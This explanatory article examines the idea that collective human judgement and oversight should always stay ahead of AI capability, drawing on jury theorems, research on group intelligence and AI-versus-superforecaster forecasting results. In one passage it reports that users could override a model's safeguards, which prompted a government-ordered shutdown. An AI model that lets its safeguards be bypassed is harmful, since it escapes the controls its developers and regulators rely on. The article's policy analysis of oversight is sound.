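# Keeping collective human decision-making ahead of AI capability: what it would mean and whether it is achievable

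## The proposal and the terms it uses

The lead requirement is the proposal that humanity's collective intelligence and oversight must always exceed the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Writers who hold some version of it see it as a condition of safety. As long as people together judge better than AI systems and keep the power to correct them, people can notice and undo a dangerous mistake. If AI systems surpass human judgment, people may lose the chance to do either.

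An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take actions, sometimes for days, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Capability is what a system can accomplish, whether or not its developers intended it. The capability frontier, or simply the frontier, consists of the most capable systems that a developer, or the world, has built or deployed so far. The Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would regulate frontier companies, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's definition of frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The announcement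 sets no threshold for which models count. Any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, because the frontier moves with each release.

Superintelligence usually means a system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, meaning a system that can do any cognitive task a person can, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

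Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems and judge well together, as distinct from the abilities of its individual members. Collective decision-making is the process by which a committee, an electorate or a parliament arrives at one choice for all of its members. A group with high collective intelligence can still make decisions badly, for instance when the member who knows the answer never gets to speak. Oversight means having enough understanding of what an AI system does, and enough power over it, to correct or stop it.

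### A government decides on a release

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes an unnamed source who told the news site Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had already alarmed Washington and Wall Street with its skill at finding security flaws in software.

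To satisfy the lead requirement, the officials would have had to find out what GPT-5.6 could do, including things its developer had not thought to test, and judge whether banks, hospitals and software makers could cope if strangers used those abilities. They would also have needed a way to withdraw the model if they were wrong. Because the requirement applies "at every moment", even a correct judgment would not meet it if it came half a year late, so they would have had to finish all this before the release and then start again for the next model.

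The US government clearly had the power to stop a model. Shortly before, the Commerce Department had used its export control powers against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, after reports that users could override its safeguards, and had given the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown that followed lasted nineteen days.

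It is much harder to tell whether the officials understood the models they were stopping. A presidential order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covers. De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that a review without published thresholds and deadlines leaves everything to official discretion. This matters for the lead requirement because oversight takes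 both power and understanding, and outsiders can see that the government has the power but cannot check whether it has the understanding. The arrangement also lacks a firm legal basis. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, a survey of American rules, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that Congress has not passed the bills that would make evaluation before deployment mandatory.

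### Where the idea comes from

The lead requirement seems to have no single founding text. Several writers have made related claims for different reasons, and they disagree about what should stay ahead of what.

The nearest thing to an early statement of the proposal comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they make. But because machines work faster than their makers can follow, he worried that this understanding may come after a machine has finished its task, too late for criticism to be useful. He concluded that, to avoid disaster, people's understanding of their machines "should in general develop pari passu with the performance of the machine" (at an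 equal pace). He compared the danger to driving a car that may hit a wall before the driver has seen it and braked.

Wiener could point to the draughts programs of his day, which learned from their own record of play and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours. He also saw why an off switch is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. People who have an off switch but no information about the machine are in the same condition. Wiener's request was weaker than the lead requirement. He wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance, but he did not ask that people remain more intelligent than the machine in general. He did expect the brain to stay superior at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least".

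The cosmologist Max Tegmark gave the idea its best-known image. Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. Power feeds on itself, since each technology helps to build the next. Wisdom has traditionally come from mistakes: people invented fire and later the fire extinguisher, the car and later the seat belt. Wisdom could lag for a while because it always had time to catch up. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, Tegmark argues, the first mistake might be the last, so the wisdom has to come in advance. (Wiener had seen a case of this too. Nobody can train a machine to run a nuclear war on experience of real ones, he wrote, because enough experience would probably mean that humanity was already gone.)

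Tegmark blames the lag in wisdom on incentives that lead to a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although all would be better off if they changed together. Overfishing is one of his examples. If he is right, a highly intelligent population could still lose the race, and the remedy lies as much in laws and economic arrangements as in technical research. However, he proposes no unit for measuring wisdom against power, so the image of a race can't be used to determine which is ahead today.

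Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop the methods behind today's models, has also called on people to become collectively wiser. He describes the obstacle as partly psychological, because machines smarter than their makers still sound like science fiction and people have a mental block about consequences outside their here and now, even when the evidence points to them. He adds that strong interests shape government decisions and that most citizens have only a superficial idea of what could go wrong.

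Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, comes closest to the wording of the lead requirement. In Futurism he recommended pooling human minds in networks as perhaps the best approach to "keeping humanity ahead of purely artificial intelligences". In VentureBeat in 2024, he predicted that AI systems would soon outthink every individual person, and he put his hope in "collective superintelligence", large groups of people linked by software to deliberate live. He argues that such a group has human values from the start because it consists of people. He does not promise that the lead will last. He writes that how long people can stay ahead depends on whether AI keeps accelerating or reaches a plateau, and that a smarter humanity might stay ahead long enough to work out how to protect itself. He therefore treats the lead as a way to gain time, which is much less than a lead "at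 every moment".

Upworthy Science's *As Our AI Systems Get Better, So Must We* makes a similar argument. It argues that slowing AI is unlikely to work alone, because countries and companies compete so hard and global governance is so weak, and that people must therefore improve as well. Some essays on internet forums go further and propose a new kind of decentralised institution called "General Collective Intelligence". They argue that groups fail earlier than most people think, when choosing how to tackle a problem. Some problems need the one expert who can calculate the answer and others need broad consensus, but each person fights for the method they favour. Their solution is a platform on which everyone owns a private store of data and a software agent that represents them, with a shared machine-readable model of concepts connecting the agents. The essays rely on an analogy with multicellular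 life, which solved problems that single cells could not. They acknowledge that the shared model has not yet been demonstrated, so the proposal has no results yet.

The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research rejects the picture of humans and AI as two contestants. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures", which can all do things no person can do alone. One of his examples is Kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so that they can improve their own step. Weyl sees AI as another way of extending human relationships. He argues that it becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that keeps a system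 stable.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "superintelligent", which Weyl applies to anything that surpasses any individual, including a car company. The usual sense is far more demanding. His more substantive point is that if people and machines form one system, whether the whole still corrects its errors may matter more than which of them is ahead. His examples do not settle whether such systems correct their errors. Corporations and democracies can do what no member can, but they also produced the overfishing and the near misses with nuclear war that trouble Tegmark.

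### How capable the leading systems are

In late November 2026 the strongest models included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on a test of professional work but found it poor at software engineering. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) summarises measurements published that month by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Their judgement is weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on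 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the new evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives more modest figures for everyday work, estimating that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that AI does far less in real work than the test results suggest.

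### What the requirement leaves open

The lead requirement does not define the human side of the comparison. An article in The Conversation suggests comparing AI with the collective intelligence of all humanity, including people's tools, from papyrus to the internet and "even AI itself". If AI counts as one of those tools, every advance at the frontier also strengthens the human side, which can then hardly fall behind. If AI is excluded, the comparison is with people working without it, although they now make many of their decisions with its help. The human side could also mean either all of humanity or only the people who decide. Eight billion people may know a great deal between them, but a handful of officials decided what happened to GPT-5.6, and they had a month at most.

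It is just as unclear what to compare. A model that can build an operating system but cannot design a useful evaluation has no single level of ability, and neither does a parliament. Even on one test, a model's score can depend on its supporting software. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one layer of supporting software and 62.7% with the organisers' neutral version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

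Finally, "ahead" could mean better on average, better at every task, or better only at the tasks where failure would be a catastrophe. It could also refer to the quality of a judgement or to its speed. These can differ greatly, as with Wiener's driver, who knows to stop the car but may hit the wall before reacting.

The requirement can be read in three ways that are specific enough to test. The ability reading requires human groups to perform better than AI systems at the tasks that matter. Testing this for GPT-5.6 would have meant comparing it with, for example, the best teams of security researchers at finding and repairing software flaws. The requirement fails on this reading if the model outperforms human groups at even one important task.

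Under the oversight reading, people may be worse than the system at the task, provided that they can reliably check, correct and stop it. The officials would then have needed evidence that OpenAI's safeguards hold against determined users, that someone would notice if they failed, and that access could be ended in time. Satisfying one reading does not guarantee satisfying the other. People fully control a pocket calculator even though it beats them at arithmetic, and a group could outperform a system at every task and still have no way to switch it off.

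Under the margin reading, nobody builds or deploys an AI system beyond the level that people can currently supervise. This reading does not require supervision to improve, whereas the oversight reading requires it to become good enough for whatever developers produce. Withholding GPT-5.6 from the public would have met only part of the margin reading's condition, because a model that its own developer cannot supervise violates it even before release. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that the government's policy slows the release of models but does not restrict their training, so the systems inside the companies move further and further beyond the ones the public can use.

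## How groups come to judge better than their members, and what limits them

On the ability reading, human groups compete with AI systems, and they can draw on about eight billion people. How much that helps depends on what each additional person adds to a group's judgement.

A group can gain from its size in two ways. It can pool its members' separate judgements, as in counting votes or averaging guesses. It can also divide labour, so that members do different parts of a job and rely on each other's results. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, similarly distinguish the "wisdom of crowds", which needs hardly any interaction, from collective intelligence in the narrower sense, which arises when people adjust to one another as they work.

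### Pooling independent judgements

In 1924 the psychologist Gordon found that group averages of people's estimates of an object's weight were more accurate than the individual estimates, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones, according to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016). Nesta's *Making the most of the CI opportunity* explains that this works because people make slightly different mistakes, so guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low.

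The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, had proved a related result for votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same probability p of voting correctly, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so that knowing one member is mistaken doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. This is because the share of correct votes in a large group is likely to be close to p, which is more than half.

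For an odd number of members, the probability of a correct majority is

P(n) = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right. With three members who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. The formula gives these results for larger groups:

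| Members | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 53% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 58% | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 74% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The benefit of adding members falls quickly. When members are right 60% of the time, growing the group from one person to 11 raises its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points per added person. The next 90 people add a quarter of a point each, and the 900 after them add about two thousandths of a point each. If people are wrong more often than right on a question, as in the last column, a larger group is more reliably wrong.

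Condorcet assumed that all members are equally able, and without that assumption a larger group can be worse. If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the three are right only 79% of the time. It takes a group of about 41 people at the 60% level to match the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a familiar problem in choosing committees, because each weaker member lowers the average ability but also helps to outvote individual mistakes. In the worst case, when new members are close to guessing, the group's accuracy can fall towards 50% as it grows.

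The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network. Whether a government should accept a given risk in exchange for cheaper medicine depends partly on values, and some philosophers doubt that questions of value have correct answers. With three or more options, majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What shared error does

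The assumption of independence causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, such as the number of computers that a software flaw exposes. Nobody leans systematically high or low, each estimate has an error variance of σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the group's average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

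m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so n correlated estimates are worth m independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, which sounds small, 100 people are worth about nine independent estimators and 1,000 people are worth about ten. All eight billion people would also be worth ten, because m can never exceed 1/r. If the correlation fell to 0.01, the same 1,000 people would be worth 91. A group of 1,000 would therefore gain much more from making its errors less alike than from recruiting the rest of humanity.

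People's errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Two jurors who vote in secret may have believed the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, a shared language or method, and even noise or heat in the room among the causes that push many votes in the same direction. A newer cause is that many people consult the same AI models before they decide.

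The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling, which is the probability that the circumstances favour a correct judgement plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. For example, members might be right 60% of the time on average, as before, because each is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which happens in one case out of four. The majority in a group of 11 is then right about 71% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 75%. Adding more members makes practically no difference, because a huge group is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading.

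Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is the usual situation in many expert panels and arguably in every courtroom. It could easily arise when officials review a new AI model. If they all rely on the developer's own test results, a flaw in the tests misleads them all, and doubling the number of officials does not help. Having some of them run new tests would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a comparable example in which several doctors each perform a separate test for a virus on the same patient, so each brings new evidence as well as another opinion.

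Discussion has mixed effects on a group's judgment. When members share what they know, each judges from a wider range of sources, which should make each more accurate. But their sources also become more alike, and so do their remaining errors. The gain is greatest when members start out knowing different things and speak up about them. Nesta notes that status differences can silence lower-status members, and that a group may dismiss an idea because it conflicts with its members' assumptions.

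### Experiments on groups that work together

Condorcet's formula covers people who only vote. Psychologists have also studied small groups that solve problems together, and AI Impacts summarises several of the older experiments. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. On two puzzles that nobody solved, the groups mostly rejected wrong suggestions, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had people play a version of "twenty questions" alone, in pairs and in fours. Groups beat individuals, but the fours did no better than the pairs.

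Some of this advantage requires no teamwork. If each of four people has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle alone, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 59%. A group may therefore beat the average individual only because one member knew the answer.

The best-known modern research tests instead whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number, the general intelligence factor, or g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called c. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over scarce resources. Groups that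 did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the second for only 18%. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50%.

Each group then played draughts against a computer. The group's c score predicted the result, with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlations for its members' average intelligence (0.18) and its most intelligent member's score (0.13) were not statistically significant. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and an architectural design task, and again found a strong first factor, which explained 44% of the variance. Intelligence predicted how well 63 people did the design task alone, but a group's average intelligence did not predict how well the group did.

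Woolley and colleagues also found that the better groups had members who scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26 with c) and who shared the talking more evenly. Groups with more women did better too, which the researchers attributed largely to women's higher scores on the emotion test. The researchers thought it would be much easier to raise the intelligence of a group than of a person, perhaps with better tools for collaborating. If so, the human side could improve without any change in the people, so the later dispute about c matters for the lead requirement.

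The largest study supporting a general factor of collective intelligence is a meta-analysis by Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. It statistically combined 22 earlier studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for the factor. How the group worked together predicted the factor better than the members' individual skill or the group's composition did. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that the 22 studies all came from the same team of researchers, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out published studies by others, most of which contradict its finding.

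The results depend heavily on who runs the experiment. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 independent samples with 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor, c, every time they tried, while independent researchers partly or completely failed every time. Across eight samples, seven of them from Woolley and her collaborators, c predicted performance on a further task with an average correlation of 0.26. It therefore accounted for about 7% of the differences between groups (0.26 squared), compared with 27% in the original draughts experiment. Members' average intelligence predicted performance even less well in this review, with a correlation of 0.06, but earlier meta-analyses on group performance had put that correlation at 0.28. About 80% of the studies had too few groups to detect such effects reliably.

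Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the factor explains little of the performance on many tasks. They also suspected that part of the pattern came from groups that made little effort, because a few groups that score badly at everything can make scores on unrelated tasks look connected. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, but even supporters of a single factor have since described a more complicated structure. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the data from the 22 studies and found support for a hierarchy with three factors, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. In the 2024 experiment by Rowe and colleagues, which had only 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data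 better than one. Rowe and colleagues also cite Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who compared studies and found a single factor for well-structured problems such as logic puzzles, but not for loosely structured ones that involve planning, conflict or mixed motives.

Most decisions about AI are of that loosely structured kind, so a group's score on puzzles may be a poor predictor of how well it would handle them. The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that a group's performance depends on how its members work together as well as on how clever they are. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, doubts the general factor but still concludes that the task and the way members communicate matter more than their intelligence. But all these studies compare small groups with one another, so they don't show how much a group of five would gain by growing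 to 5,000.

### Organisations as superhuman intelligences

Organisations routinely coordinate thousands of people by dividing the work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence thinks better. The third form is collective superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines as many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". This excludes every existing firm and state, since each is itself a current cognitive system. Weyl sets a much lower bar by comparing organisations with a single person.

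By that lower bar, many organisations qualify. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, asked in 2016 whether human institutions are already examples of superhuman intelligence. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any doctor in it. Its staff specialise, teach each other, and catch each other's mistakes. AI Impacts concluded from an incomplete literature survey that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. It also noted that people do not use "written by a committee" as praise, and it left open whether there are tasks at which large organisations can never be much better than one person.

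The essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* goes further and treats an organisation, together with its computers, as an intelligence in its own right. It argues that economists already model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are effective at achieving them. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, that organisations are less versatile than humans. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense.

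Versatility is a fair test, because the lead requirement concerns AI systems that a user can switch from law to chemistry within a minute. A state that employs both lawyers and chemists has this range too, but it needs time to bring the right people together and act on their advice. Whether an organisation is superhuman therefore depends on the task and on how much time it has.

### Where adding people stops helping

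Communication is the first of three limits on what an organisation gains from adding people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950, so a large group cannot work by having everyone talk to everyone. If each person instead reports to one superior, 100 people need only 99 links. But most information must then pass through several people who each shorten it, and a warning from the bottom may never reach the person who decides.

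The next limit is speed. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that people can split up and do in parallel. But many tasks include steps that people must do in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. If these steps make up a share s of the work, n people finish at most n/(1 + (n − 1)s) times as fast as one. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It has the same form as the formula for correlated estimates, so it also has a ceiling, 1/s. If a safety review would take one person 300 days and a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, the review takes at least 30 days however many reviewers the government hires, and 30 days is all the time that the American framework allows before a release.

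The third limit is the ability of the best member, which matters most when a problem needs a single insight or a consistent plan. A larger group is more likely to include an exceptional person, but the returns diminish here too. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The group must also recognise that person and listen. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against an internet team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote.

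Groups can exceed their best member despite these limits. Even a brilliant person couldn't run a hospital alone, and an organisation can keep what its members learn, so that a newcomer starts from the work of people who left long ago. But the limits show that how much a group gains from having more members depends on the kind of work. Many people can search a million lines of code for security flaws at once, because each can take a different file. Deciding whether to release the AI model that found those flaws is harder to divide, because someone has to weigh all the findings together, usually against a deadline.

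Humanity's size is therefore a poor measure of its ability when comparing it with AI under the lead requirement. Another thousand people improve a vote or an estimate when they are better than chance and bring evidence that the others lack. They improve an organisation's work when the task can be divided and coordinating them takes less effort than they contribute. Even then, each person adds less than the one before. The same limits apply to machines. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model, but the copies have the same training and may make the same mistakes. However, they work faster than people, so they finish the sequential part of a task sooner.

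## How human groups and AI systems compare, task by task

The ability reading is hard to test because ability is not a single quantity, so which side is ahead can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose a human group scores 90 at judging policy and 60 at finding software flaws, while an AI system scores 60 and 90. If both tasks count equally, the two sides tie. If finding flaws counts double, the system's weighted average is 80 and the group's is 70. Counting policy judgment double reverses those averages. A side is ahead under every weighting only if it does at least as well on every task.

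The ability reading can be tested without an overall ranking, however, because it fails if an AI system beats human groups at even one important task. The test requires a list of tasks and a fair comparison between human groups and AI systems on each one.

It is hard to agree on fair terms for comparing human groups with AI systems. Researchers usually test one model, or one system built from a few models, although a developer could run thousands of copies at once. The number of copies matters a great deal for some work, such as holding conversations, which a person can do only one at a time but a model can do as many times at once as its owner pays for. It may matter much less for judgement, because copies tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

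### Forecasting

Forecasting is the main case because human crowds and AI systems answer the same questions, and later events show who was right. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − x)² over all questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by claiming 90%.

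The toughest human opponents are superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2024, 39 of them answered questions for ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and beat the best models of the time. The models then improved steadily. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a version of Grok 4.20 that ran a year later. Superforecasters still led by 0.017, about one more year of progress at that pace.

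Some developers claimed that their systems had caught up with superforecasters earlier. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111. But its developers had tested it on past events, where a web search can accidentally turn up the answer. The reviewers concluded that no developer claiming parity had yet ruled out such leaks or chance.

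ForecastBench avoids that problem by asking only about the future. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. In April 2026 superforecasters led AI systems on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). These scores are converted from Brier scores so that a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions, according to the Institute's announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

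The Institute claimed only that Cassi's system matched the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to one side would occur by chance about 41% of the time, so the data don't show which is more accurate. The human scores date from 2024, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on later questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

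*FutureEval Spring Results* describes a more direct contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, between ten professional forecasters with excellent records ("Pros") and a team of the ten best bots. The bots qualify on separate questions, and each team then pools its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. If the bots gave 60% to an event that occurred and the Pros gave 75%, the bots score −22.

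Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Did the Pros lead by more than chance could explain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

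A score of −20 means the bots typically put about 18% less probability on the actual outcome than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear in more than nine out of ten such tournaments. The best individual Pros kept a small edge over the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

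In the summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Adding machines to a pool can therefore lower its accuracy, much as adding weak voters can in Condorcet's theorem. But these were different bots of very uneven quality, so the result doesn't show how thousands of copies of the best one would perform.

On September 5th 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that there were hundreds of entrants, and that AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, however, describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. Its writer, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks models still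 have worse judgement than people but can make up for it with research. A model can do analysis in half an hour that would take him a week, and Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question.

### Disputes over the forecasting results

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objects that the test favored the humans, because it compared a single model with the median of a human crowd. Both objections have merit, since taking a median gives people the benefit of pooling their forecasts but not of discussing them.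 However, the Metaculus Pros did both and still had no clear lead in 2026, which considerably weakens Good Judgment's objection.

Good Judgment also complains about copying, because forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price for each market question. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined this further using 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

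Much of the apparent AI skill on these questions therefore comes from a crowd that, until recently, was almost entirely human. The same applies to the superforecasters, who also saw the market prices. They scored about 4.7 points more than someone copying those prices would have, and Cassi's system scored about 5.7 more. Only these two entries came close to a proven advantage over the market, and the superforecasters' figure covers only 57 resolved market questions. Copying also can't explain trading profits. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, though a few months of gains could be luck.

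### Forecasts of AI progress

For the lead requirement, a government would most need forecasts about AI itself, and forecasters have a poor record on these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, within the year.

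The Institute also runs a recurring survey of experts on AI progress, and a February 2026 report covered superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to a summary that called those views "bullish". If the objection was right, the superforecasters' expectations were out of date within five months, at least on the Institute's measure. Well-known commentators had disagreed even more. Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

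Simple trend lines were fairly accurate by comparison. From the scores up to late 2025, the Institute extrapolated that AI systems would reach parity on data questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. They reached it about a month early in both cases. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027, and the teams were nearly level by the summer of 2026. These projections answered narrower questions than the experts did, so they don't prove that extrapolating a trend is more accurate than asking an expert panel.

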